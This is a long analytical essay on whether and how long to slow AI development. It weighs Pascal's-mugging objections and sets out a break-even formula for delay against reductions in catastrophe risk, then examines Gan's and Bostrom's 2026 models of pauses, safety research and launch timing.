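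Whether slowing AI is fanatical depends mostly on how much it lowers the risk. An advocate of slowing could correctly reply that the choice does not fit the definition, because going fast is not certain to improve the world, but that uncertainty makes little difference. Someone who refuses to sacrifice 680 million people for a one-in-a-trillion improvement in the odds of survival will probably still refuse if there is a 20 percent chance that those people would have died anyway.

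The probability can also become tiny if a vast future is unlikely even when AI goes well. Like Bentham's Bulldog, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell thinks a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough. Thorstad criticises this reasoning in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*.

A 1 percent chance may be enough by itself, but the product of several small probabilities quickly becomes tiny. Suppose that a worldwide slowdown would cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, that one country has a 10 percent chance of persuading the others to join, and that humanity, if it survives, has a 1 percent chance of a vast future. That country's decision to slow down then raises the chance of a vast future by only one in a million, although none of the three assumptions seems far-fetched.

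### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Critics often compare work on AI risk to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal bliss is worth more than anything we could lose. Bostrom's dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" replaces eternal bliss with a finite but enormous reward. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal is almost sure the stranger is lying, but the stranger can keep increasing the reward until paying has the higher expected value.

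The usual reply is that the risk from AI is not tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes asking people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and occasionally 99 percent, but nobody said one in a sextillion. The author's guess is about 1 percent, roughly the chance that a given person has red hair.

This is a good answer to people who think that AI safety is about a one-in-a-sextillion risk, but Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains that it is incomplete, because what matters is how likely you are to make a difference. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. There is a 50 percent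 chance that everyone will go to hell, but this is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

The debate about AI involves three separate quantities: the chance of a catastrophe, the amount by which a policy lowers it, and the amount by which one person's actions lower it. The chance of catastrophe limits the other two, since even a perfect policy can lower a 1 percent chance by only one percentage point. But a high chance of catastrophe doesn't show that a policy would help. A pause would achieve very little, for example, if AI were 99 percent likely to kill everyone whatever we did.

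A government considering a pause should look at the effect of the policy. Suppose a worldwide slowdown would cut the risk by ten percentage points, and one government has a 10 percent chance of bringing it about but would achieve nothing by acting alone. Its decision then lowers the risk by one percentage point. That is 10,000 times the threshold in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, which argues that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is one in a million or more.

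The essay defends this threshold by describing how people deal with ordinary dangers. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, but pilots train for engine failure and plan for it before every take-off. The chance that an asteroid large enough to devastate the planet will hit Earth this century is at most about one in a million, and most people are glad that astronomers look for such asteroids.

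A commenter under the essay suggests that the quality of the evidence matters more than the size of the probability. If astronomers had good statistical models giving a new tracking programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, the commenter thinks we should take that number seriously. Pascalian probabilities, in the commenter's view, are more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. This is a problem for advocates of slowing AI, who rely heavily on judgment to estimate how much a delay would help.

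The essay accepts that the weakness of the evidence matters, but favors lowering the estimate and then treating the lower number like any other. This seems more sensible than ignoring the estimate. If someone thinks a pause would cut the risk by five percentage points and that overestimates the effect by a factor of ten, the pause still cuts the risk by half a point, which is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. But lowering the estimate does not help if a pause would increase the risk.

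Speculative estimates are also likely to be too high, because people who choose whichever option looks best tend to choose one they have overestimated. The error is likely to be larger when the evidence is poor. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* raises this problem, known as the optimizer's curse, for attempts to influence the distant future. It applies to the estimated value of a pause, and also to the claim that AI would quickly end disease and ageing.

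### How much one person can change

Individuals have much less influence than governments. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly reduce the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. Kosonen conservatively assumes that AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction over the next century and that the spending would reduce that chance by 1 percent. At the same rate, a donor who gives $10,000 would reduce the risk by one in ten billion.

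If the donor gave the money to the Against Malaria Foundation instead, it would save about 2.5 lives, so the donor does face an extreme tradeoff between a nearly certain good and a tiny change in the odds of survival. The gift to AI safety saves more lives in expectation if humanity's future contains more than 25 billion lives, but *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* counts one in ten billion as a reasonable example of a Pascalian probability. An anti-fanatic could therefore want governments to slow AI and still give their own money to prevent malaria.

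Some people may have more influence through their work than through donations. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, estimates that a volunteer has between a one in 100,000 and a one in 10 million chance of swinging a US presidential election. He guesses that a talented person who spends their life trying to avert a global catastrophe has a chance of succeeding only ten to a hundred times smaller. Thornley is also fairly optimistic, because most people are only about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. But a short chain of acquaintances may carry very little influence. If each of four people has a 1 percent chance of persuading the next, the message has a one in 100 million chance of getting through.

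A campaigner's tiny chance of success shrinks the expected harm and the expected benefit of a delay by the same factor. Suppose that a ten-year slowdown would cut the risk by ten percentage points. Counting only people now alive, it would lose 544 million lives and save about 750 million in expectation. A campaigner who raises the probability of this slowdown by one in ten million adds about 54 expected deaths and saves about 75 lives in expectation. So if the slowdown is worthwhile, making it slightly more likely is too. The campaigner is certain to give up only their own time and money.

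### Whether small contributions to a large effect are fanatical

Voting is the most familiar case in which many people each have a tiny chance of making a difference. In an election with n voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly between 1/n and 10/n, so in a large country it can easily be less than one in a million. But a better government benefits everyone, so the benefit grows with the population as the chance shrinks. Wiblin has never heard anyone reject political campaigning just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. He sees no point between voting and reducing existential risk at which we should stop trusting expected value.

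This comparison is weaker than it looks. Many people vote because they enjoy it or think democracy depends on people voting. They might not accept a one-in-ten-million chance as a reason to give up a career instead of an hour.

A stronger argument is that ignoring small probabilities one at a time can lead to disaster. Crossing a road without looking carries a risk of injury of about eight in a million, according to a rough estimate in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. Someone who crossed this way once a day for 60 years would have about a 16 percent chance of being injured. The same thing can happen when different people make the choices. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If there were five million systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance, firing all of them would stop the asteroid more than 99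 percent of the time. But if every operator ignored one-in-a-million chances, nobody would fire.

Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities should consider whether the whole group has a reasonable chance of making a difference. A commenter under the summary objects that nobody can choose what the whole group does. It is unclear why someone who cares only about the consequences of their own options should care about a probability that none of those options can bring about. This is a serious objection to Kosonen's solution, but it does not justify the operators' rule, which still leads to everyone's death when everyone follows it.

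Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to come up with a view that rules out mainstream work on the long-term future without also ruling out wearing seat belts, voting, or building safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

Adding more people does not always help, though. If a billion people paid Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them would be rewarded would be almost the same as if one person paid, because it depends on whether the mugger has magical powers. A campaign to slow AI resembles voting in that more campaigners can make a slowdown more likely, but it resembles the mugging in that they can't make the slowdown more effective. If a slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, a campaigner's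 small contribution is no more fanatical than a vote. If it would cut the risk by only one in a trillion, even a billion campaigners could not raise humanity's chance of survival by more than that.

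## How large a reduction in risk a slowdown must buy

The break-even reduction is the smallest cut in catastrophe risk, in percentage points, that justifies a given delay. For someone who ranks options by expected value, the calculation uses four quantities. P is the chance of catastrophe without a delay, d is the share of people now alive who would die during the delay, and Δ is the amount by which the delay cuts the risk. M is the value of all later generations, on a scale where everyone now alive is worth 1 in total.

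Going fast gives a 1 − P chance of a future worth 1 + M. Slowing down gives a slightly better chance, 1 − P + Δ, of a future worth slightly less, 1 − d + M, because some people die while they wait. The two options are equally good when

(1 − P)(1 + M) = (1 − P + Δ)(1 − d + M).

Solving for Δ gives the break-even reduction:

Δ* = (1 − P) × d / (1 − d + M).

The numerator is the expected loss from the delay, and the denominator is what remains to be saved if the delay averts a catastrophe. For a ten-year delay in the running example, d is 8.3 percent and the numerator is about 0.066, or 544 million people. If later generations are given no weight, the denominator is 0.917, so the delay must cut the risk by 7.2 percentage points.

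| Delay | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 10 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.0023 | 0.000025 |
| 1 year | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.060 | 0.00066 |
| 10 years | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.0066 |
| 40 years | 40 (impossible) | 16 | 2.5 | 0.027 |

These figures are in percentage points and assume a 20 percent risk without delay. A 40-year delay cannot break even at M = 0, because it would have to reduce a 20 percent risk by 40 points. If only living people count, a delay can be worthwhile only if it kills a smaller share of them than the catastrophe would in expectation. At a 20 percent risk, that rules out any delay longer than about 24 years, even one that makes AI perfectly safe. At a 5 percent risk, the limit is six years.

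The formula counts only lives. It omits the extra years people would enjoy if a slowdown merely postponed a catastrophe, and this omission favours going fast. It also omits the wealth that AI might have brought during the delay, and that omission favours slowing down. Bostrom's 2026 model of the M = 0 case counts years of life instead. As before, Δ is net of any new dangers the delay creates.

A delay can pass the test as a whole even though its last few years do not. Suppose the first five years of a delay cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent, and the next five cut it from 10 to 8. If we count only living people, the full ten years pass easily, because they cut the risk by 12 points and the test requires only 7.2. But the second five years fail on their own, because they cut it by only two points and the test requires 4.1. At M = 1, the test requires slightly less than two points, so the second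 five years just pass.

### The moderate-future argument

Small values of M describe ordinary attitudes. About 130 million babies are born each year, so at that rate another 8.2 billion people will be born in the next 63 years. Someone who gives all of them full weight, and no weight to anyone born later, has an M of 1. If generations stay the same size, someone who gives each generation half the weight of the one before also has an M of 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. If each generation gets 90 percent of the weight of the one before, M is 9.

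M can also be small because the future is short. In Thorstad's model, if every century has a 20 percent risk of extinction and 10 billion people live in each one, M is only about 5. A ten-year delay then has to cut this century's risk by about 1.1 percentage points.

A ten-year delay breaks even if it cuts a 20 percent risk by 3.5 percentage points when M is 1, or by 0.61 points when M is 10. The moderate-future argument relies on reductions of this size, and even the smaller one is about 6,000 times larger than one in a million. M would have to be about 66,000 for the break-even reduction to fall to one in a million. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth puts M at about 1.2 million, which lowers the break-even reduction to one in 18 million.

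People who believe in a vast future can use the moderate-future argument too, because a delay that passes the test at M = 10 also passes at any higher M. So capping the weight of the future, as bounded utility does, need not change whether a delay that cuts the risk by several percentage points passes.

M is the difference in value between humanity's future and the future that would follow a catastrophe. If AI successors would be worth as much as our descendants, which Barnett sees no good reason to deny, M is zero. But their civilization doesn't have to be much worse than ours for the argument to work. If human survival would lead to 820 billion future lives and an AI civilization would be worth 90 percent as much, M is still 10.

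### The rates of exchange people state

In *Winning the power to lose*, Grace (2025) argued that the stakes of AI put most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive. Barnett replied in the comments that his disagreements with others are often about values as well as facts. Several people then stated how much a year of delay would have to reduce existential risk for them to accept it.

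Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would accept a year's delay for a 0.002 percentage point cut in risk if deaths were the delay's only harm. All things considered, he asks for a cut of about 0.1 points, because a nuclear war, a pandemic or another shock during the delay could mean that AI is developed under worse government. He put the chance of such a shock at around 1 percent a year, and assumed that the United States was already taking strong action to make AI safe. On these figures, the danger of a shock makes up almost all of the harm he sees in a delay.

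Greenblatt also thinks that 0.1 is close to common sense. He thinks most people do not find death so bad after a reasonably long and healthy life, and care more about their children being able to grow up. Barnett thinks common sense is nearer to 1. He points out that people spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, that governments run up large debts, and that birth rates have fallen sharply, none of which suggests much concern for later generations. Greenblatt replies that people also invest very little in defeating ageing. He suggests using the death rate of Americans in their thirties, 0.25 percent a year, as a guide to what people care about, and halving it to allow for their greater concern for children.

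Two other commenters' estimates were further apart. Logan Riggs, who counted only living people, reasoned that about 1 percent of them die each year, so a year's delay would have to cut the risk by at least one percentage point to be worthwhile. The commenter habryka would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and guessed that the most society would accept is closer to 0.01 percent.

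The formula can convert each of these rates into a value of M, using the running example's 20 percent risk.

| Stated rate | Points per year of delay | Implied M |
|---|---|---|
| Riggs, counting living people only | 1 | 0 |
| Greenblatt, on common sense | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| habryka, on what society would accept | 0.01 | 65 |
| Greenblatt's own, if deaths are the only cost | 0.002 | 330 |

Riggs's rate is a little stricter than the formula, which requires 0.67 points at M = 0. The table omits Greenblatt's all-things-considered rate because it mostly reflects the dangers of delay, so it is weak evidence of the weight he gives to later generations.

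The rates differ by a factor of 500, but none depends on an astronomical future. An M of 330 corresponds to 2.7 trillion future lives. Someone using Bostrom's Earth-bound total would accept a year's delay for a cut in risk about 3,700 times smaller than the smallest in the table. At a 20 percent risk, Barnett's refusal to delay ten years for a one-percentage-point cut also fits any M below 5.7.

These are guesses from a comment thread, and the claims about common sense are not based on asking the public. People's answers may also depend on how the question is framed. Greenblatt noted that people might refuse to add 0.1 percent to the risk to get AI a year sooner, yet also refuse to wait a year to remove the same 0.1 percent.

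### How likely a catastrophe is

Estimates of the risk range from a few percent to the AI Futures Project's 75 percent. In the exchange under Grace's post, Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4 percent, and Riggs put the risk at around 10 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers, published in 2025, with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100.

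These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Some cover 30 years and others a single burst of rapid progress, and an AI takeover might leave many people alive. Greenblatt thinks the chance of survival could make about a factor of two difference for someone who cares only about current lives. The estimates also assume different amounts of safety work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) gives a 7 percent risk of takeover if countries cooperate and spend ten years on safety, and 75 percent if almost nobody makes an effort. So a person's risk estimate may already depend on whether they expect AI to slow down.

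A higher risk lowers the expected loss from a delay and leaves more risk to remove. If we count only people alive today, a one-year delay must cut the risk by 0.80 percentage points to be worthwhile when the risk is 4 percent, 0.67 points when it is 20 percent, and 0.21 points when it is 75 percent. As a share of the total risk, the required cut falls much faster, from a fifth of a 4 percent risk to a thirtieth of a 20 percent risk and less than one part in 350 of a 75 percent risk.

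### What people think slowing would achieve

Greenblatt guesses that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less would halve existential risk. In the running example, that is a reduction of ten points, and a five-year slowdown needs a reduction of only 3.5 points even if later generations count for nothing. He also thinks that a two-year pause, in the conditions he considers likely, would reduce the risk of takeover by about a half or perhaps a third. If the risk is 4 percent, as Barnett estimates, halving it removes two points, more than the 1.6 that a two-year pause requires at M = 0. Reducing it by a third would be too little at M = 0 but enough at M = 1. If Greenblatt is right about what a short pause achieves, even someone who accepts Barnett's estimate has a reason to want one.

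The AI Futures Project's illustrative cut in risk from 75 to around 40 percent assumes that the United States stays ahead of China. The group estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped completely, which limits how much delay the plan can use. If the delay is about a year, the 35-point cut is more than 150 times what the formula requires at M = 0. Even if the group greatly overestimated the effect, the delay would still be worthwhile, provided that it does not increase the risk.

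The same group has also proposed a delay as long as the one in the running example. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Development pauses in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restarts in 2040, as Gan (2026) describes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Systems at that level could do a lot of medical research during the pause, so the plan would probably lead to far fewer than 680 million deaths, and a correspondingly smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

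### Gan's model

Gan turns the AI Futures Project's judgments into a model of how delay produces safety. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Keeping a powerful model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every step forward. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the danger at every later stage is multiplied by e^(−S). Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger.

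The important unknown is how fast S grows. Gan chooses a rate that reproduces the AI Futures Project's cut from 75 to 40 percent, on the assumption that the cut comes from a 12-month pause at the start. The calculation goes as follows:

- A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) is 0.75.
- A month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, so a year of it leaves 35.6 percent.
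- That reduces the total hazard to 0.493, and the danger of waiting for a year adds 0.018.
- The new total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

The best policy in the model is to learn first and develop later. For a year, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path 12 months late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, it can do so with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as the fitted rate, and to 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive. The lab's customers get nothing for 30 months. A shorter version, with 7.5 months of learning, reduces the risk to 8 percent only if safety research is as productive as the fitted rate.

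These results cannot show that slowing AI works, because the model takes the benefit of slowing as an input. Gan relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, which include the 18 months and the year's lead over a rival. Gan's other assumptions include that computing power doubles every six months, that half of the danger comes from models already in use, and that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts.

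The model is more useful for showing what else must be true for a pause to be justified. The initial risk need not be high. If the risk at full speed is only 5 percent and a year's pause removes the same proportion of the hazard, the risk falls to about 2 percent. That cut of three percentage points is almost four times the reduction needed to justify a year's delay at M = 0.

The productivity of safety research matters much more. If the research produces nothing, a rule that limits the share of computing power used for development raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because dangerous models stay in use longer. A rule that makes labs do their research with older models raises it by about 17 points. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by nearly five points, but only because the lab returns with more computing power and passes through the most dangerous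 stages faster. If faster progress makes each step more dangerous, that benefit could disappear.

People also disagree about when to pause. The AI Futures Project most wants to slow down late, when the risk of going too fast is greatest and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, it is best to pause at the beginning, because early knowledge makes every later stage safer. A pause at the usual level of safety effort does more harm than good in that scenario after about the sixteenth month. But if AI progress triples the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start is just after the ninth month. Nobody knows how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, so it is unclear which scenario is closer to the truth.

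A rival that keeps going can undo much of the benefit of a slowdown. When Gan adds a second country that develops AI at full speed, some rules make the leading country's AI safer but increase the risk for the world. A monthly cap on risk does this because it slows the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up by building very capable systems of its own.

### The case that delay achieves almost nothing

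Barnett doubts that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce his 4 percent risk. He points out that planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, discovered what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. He thinks AI is following the same pattern, since models have become better at doing what users want and at following their safety guidelines. In his view, a pause would interrupt this process and leave researchers with little to learn from.

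The comparison works best for problems that society can survive and study. A plane crash kills the people on board, and investigators then make the next plane safer. As the AI Futures Project points out, learning from failures doesn't help when a single failure is irreversible. Barnett could reply that AI systems will fail in many smaller ways before they are able to take over, and that we will discover those failures through wide use. This is plausible, but it depends on small failures resembling the large one. A system that is too weak to take over might behave well only because it is weak.

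Greenblatt's proposal also avoids much of the objection. He would pause when AI systems can do all the work relevant to safety, and would stop only the growth of their underlying abilities. Companies could still find new uses for existing systems, so the experience that Barnett values would keep accumulating. Similarly, in Gan's model, half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power and could come from studying systems already in use. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger against a ban on using AI than against a pause in making it more powerful.

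There is little direct evidence on whether safety research is keeping up. Gan cites a 2024 warning by leading AI researchers that safety research was lagging, and Amodei's more recent argument that today's models make it far more productive than it was a few years ago. Both could be right, because the same models also speed up the research that makes AI more dangerous. The two kinds of research are also hard to tell apart. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to be a mixture, and assumes that if companies used 25 percent of their computing power for safety research, that research would advance AI's abilities as much as another 5 percent used for development.

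### How much of the dispute is about facts

Barnett suspected that his core disagreement with Greenblatt was about facts, and the formula supports this when the delay is short. If the initial risk is 20 percent, a five-year slowdown must cut it by 3.5 percentage points to be worthwhile at M = 0, and by 0.30 points at M = 10. If Greenblatt is right that the slowdown would halve the risk, it is worthwhile at either value. If it would cut the risk by only a thousandth of a point, it is worthwhile only if M is above 3,000. So two people can easily agree about this slowdown while disagreeing about M, but probably not while disagreeing this much about its effect.

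Someone unsure who is right does not need a large M either. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that five years would cut the risk by ten percentage points, and a 90 percent chance that they would achieve nothing. The expected cut is one point, which is enough if M is at least 2.4. If they also think there is a 10 percent chance that the slowdown would add five points of risk, the expected cut falls to half a point, and M has to be at least 5.7. A modest concern for later generations can therefore justify a slowdown that will probably do no good, without relying on tiny probabilities.

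Values matter more when the delay lasts for decades. Suppose everyone agreed that a 40-year ban would cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent. The ban breaks even when M is about 2, so people who think later generations matter three times as much as the present one should support it, and people who think the two matter equally should oppose it.

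## The case for waiting when only people alive now count

The present-lives argument for slowing AI counts only people alive today. Bostrom's 2026 paper adds up the years of life these people can expect, and it is the most detailed attempt to work out how long someone who reasons this way should want to wait.

Bostrom's paper began to circulate in February 2026. He concludes in the abstract that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom called the paper a bit of a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. In many of the paper's models the best launch date is early, but the same models also support waiting in many cases. Correcting one of their inputs makes the case for waiting much stronger.

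### Launch now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If a launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, and the average person lives another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the chance of failure is x, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent.

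The highest tolerable risk depends heavily on how long people would live after a success. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. If it let people live for a million years, a one in 25,000 chance of success would be enough to justify going ahead, so the case for speed can be fanatical too.

A critic pointed out that Bostrom's model treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone exactly like killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that it would also make the survivors and the victims very unequal. He also said the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy on these assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. In the paper, he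 adds that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

### When to stop waiting

A comparison between today and never tells us little about delay, so Bostrom's timing model adds the possibility of waiting while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. It uses four quantities:

- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
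- P is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces P. If it removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.8), or about 0.223.

Now compare launching today with launching a little later. For each year of waiting, people lose m0 × (1 − P) × 1,400 years of life on average, because some of them die before a launch that would have succeeded. They gain r × P × 1,400 years because the launch is safer. They also gain the year itself, which they get to live whatever happens afterwards. Dividing everything by 1,400 turns that last year into m1, so waiting is worthwhile as long as

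r × P + m1 > m0 × (1 − P), or equivalently P > (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk falls to 9.8 percent, which takes about 3.2 years. That wait raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,169, and any wait shorter than about 7.7 years is better than launching at once. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best wait is about 8.8 years, when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. If it starts at 5 percent and falls by a fifth each year, it is already below 9.8 percent, so there is no reason to wait.

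People should wait longest when safety research proceeds at a moderate pace. With a 50 percent risk, they should launch at once if research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, because waiting reduces the risk too slowly. They should wait 9.4 years if it removes 10 percent a year, but only 1.7 years if it removes 90 percent, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research removes nothing, r is zero and the rule again gives 97 percent.

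The rule would not postpone the launch forever, though one commenter worried that people could apply it again next year and get the same answer. After a year, a 20 percent risk has fallen to 16 percent and the remaining wait is 2.2 years.

The timing rule also avoids the fanaticism of the choice between now and never. If a successful launch let people live forever, m1 would be zero, and the best wait in the 20 percent case would shrink only from 3.2 years to 3.1. Waiting and rushing both offer a chance at the same long life, so making that life longer raises the value of both options and adds little to the case for launching sooner.

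### How many people die during a delay

At a death rate of 2.5 percent, about 205 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive would die in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, even by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Over ten years, 1.8 billion people die in his model, compared with 680 million in the running example.

A model that assumes a constant death rate makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but most of them are young or middle-aged and will die several decades from now. To match that average while giving people the same chance of dying every year, the model has to place many of those deaths too early.

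Using the current death rate of about 0.77 percent instead lengthens the wait in the 20 percent case from 3.2 years to 8.5. But a constant 0.77 percent is too low for long delays, because it implies that people have 130 years left on average. When only people alive now count, no babies join the group, so it gets older every year and its death rate rises. The right wait is somewhere between the two figures.

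A simple way to fit both facts is to start the annual death rate at 0.77 percent and let it grow by 3.7 percent of itself each year, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. The rate then takes more than three decades to reach the 2.5 percent that Bostrom uses from the start. The table shows the best length of wait under each assumption.

| Starting risk | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Death rate 2.5% | Death rate 0.77% | Rising death rate |
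|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | None | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 20% | 3.2 years | 8.5 years | 7.2 years |
| 50% | 5% | 8.8 years | 28 years | 17 years |

When the wait is short, the rising rate gives answers closer to those from the low figure, because whether to wait another month depends on how many people are dying at that point. In the 20 percent case, about 500 million people would die during the 7.2-year wait, and the risk of catastrophe would fall to 4 percent. In expectation, about 7.4 billion of the people now alive would live to see a successful launch, compared with 6.6 billion if the launch happened today.

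### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which makes 1,400 years count for about 33 and the 40 years people can already expect count for about 18. Discounting shrinks the possible gain far more than the possible loss, so the highest tolerable risk when choosing between now and never drops from 97 percent to 44 percent, and the best waits get longer.

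Life after AI might also be better, not just longer, which has the opposite effect. The table shows the best waiting times if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. It still uses the 2.5 percent death rate, so all the waiting times are probably too short.

| Assumption | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
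| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after AI twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after AI ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |

The better life after AI would be, the more risk is acceptable at launch, but only up to a limit. On the assumptions in the table, nobody should launch while the risk is above 34 percent, even if that life would be infinitely good. Another model, in which extra years matter less as a life gets longer, lengthens the waits somewhat further.

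Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the worst off. He argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. He notes that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations.

Bostrom's argument could reverse and favor waiting if a life of about seventy years is already complete. The worst off would then be young people who might die before reaching that age, and a hasty launch threatens them most. Bostrom doubts that extra years lose their value at seventy. He suspects that people believe they do because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in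 exchange for excellent health.

This is a good reason to value long lives, but it does not establish how much sooner AI should arrive for the sake of the worst off. Bostrom does not estimate the size of the effect, which depends on new treatments reaching poor people quickly.

### Pausing once the system exists

In the models so far, safety research proceeds at a steady pace. The wait-and-test argument is based on Bostrom's view that it would speed up once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers could then test that system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which lessons will carry over.

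In his main scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. The first 1.3 years would cut a 20 percent risk to about 10.5 percent. At 5 percent a year, the next five years would cut it only to about 8 percent.

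The first 1.3 years of the pause reduce the risk by more than seven percentage points a year, and the next five reduce it by about half a point a year. Counting only present lives, a year's delay in the running example has to reduce the risk by roughly 0.7 points to be worthwhile, so the first 1.3 years are easily worthwhile but the next five are not. If the system already exists, the best pause in this scenario is about four months for a 5 percent risk, 1.3 years for a 20 or 50 percent risk, and 6.3 years for an 80 percent risk.

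The 1.3-year figure recurs because Bostrom assumes that rapid progress ends then. He chose the rates of progress for illustration and did not measure them. The general pattern is more believable than the exact length, since researchers usually learn more from the actual system than from a rough substitute and solve the easier problems first. But if the hardest problems take ten years however good the system is, ending the wait after 1.3 years would be a mistake.

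The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the pause itself is. Systems close to superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or set off a war. If the death rate doubled when such systems appeared, the best pause for a 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

#### Whether to hurry first

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the period before the system exists. If that period would normally last five years and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan in his model is to skip all five years and then pause for 1.3 years.

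The advice to hurry is much less secure than the advice to pause. It relies on the high death rate and on the assumption that a rushed project starts with no more risk than a patient one. If early research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, using the rising death rate changes the best plan from skipping all five years of that research to doing about 3.4 of them. Both plans include the pause at the end.

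#### What tests add

Safety work can make a system less dangerous and also reveal how dangerous it is. To model the second benefit, Bostrom supposes that developers start with seven possible values for the risk, ranging from 1 to 99 percent, and consider each equally likely. They run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails 20 percent of the time.

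Even a crude test like this can change the developers' estimate a lot. Their average estimate starts at 50 percent. If they tested the system at once, a pass would lower it to about 20 percent and a fail would raise it to about 80 percent. With repeated tests, they could launch fairly soon after a series of passes and keep working after a series of fails, which they couldn't do if they had set the launch date in advance.

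Testing therefore doesn't always lengthen the wait. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk at launch. In another, it pushes the average launch back from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk from 23 to 21 percent. People are better off in expectation in both scenarios, because testing mostly delays the systems that need delaying.

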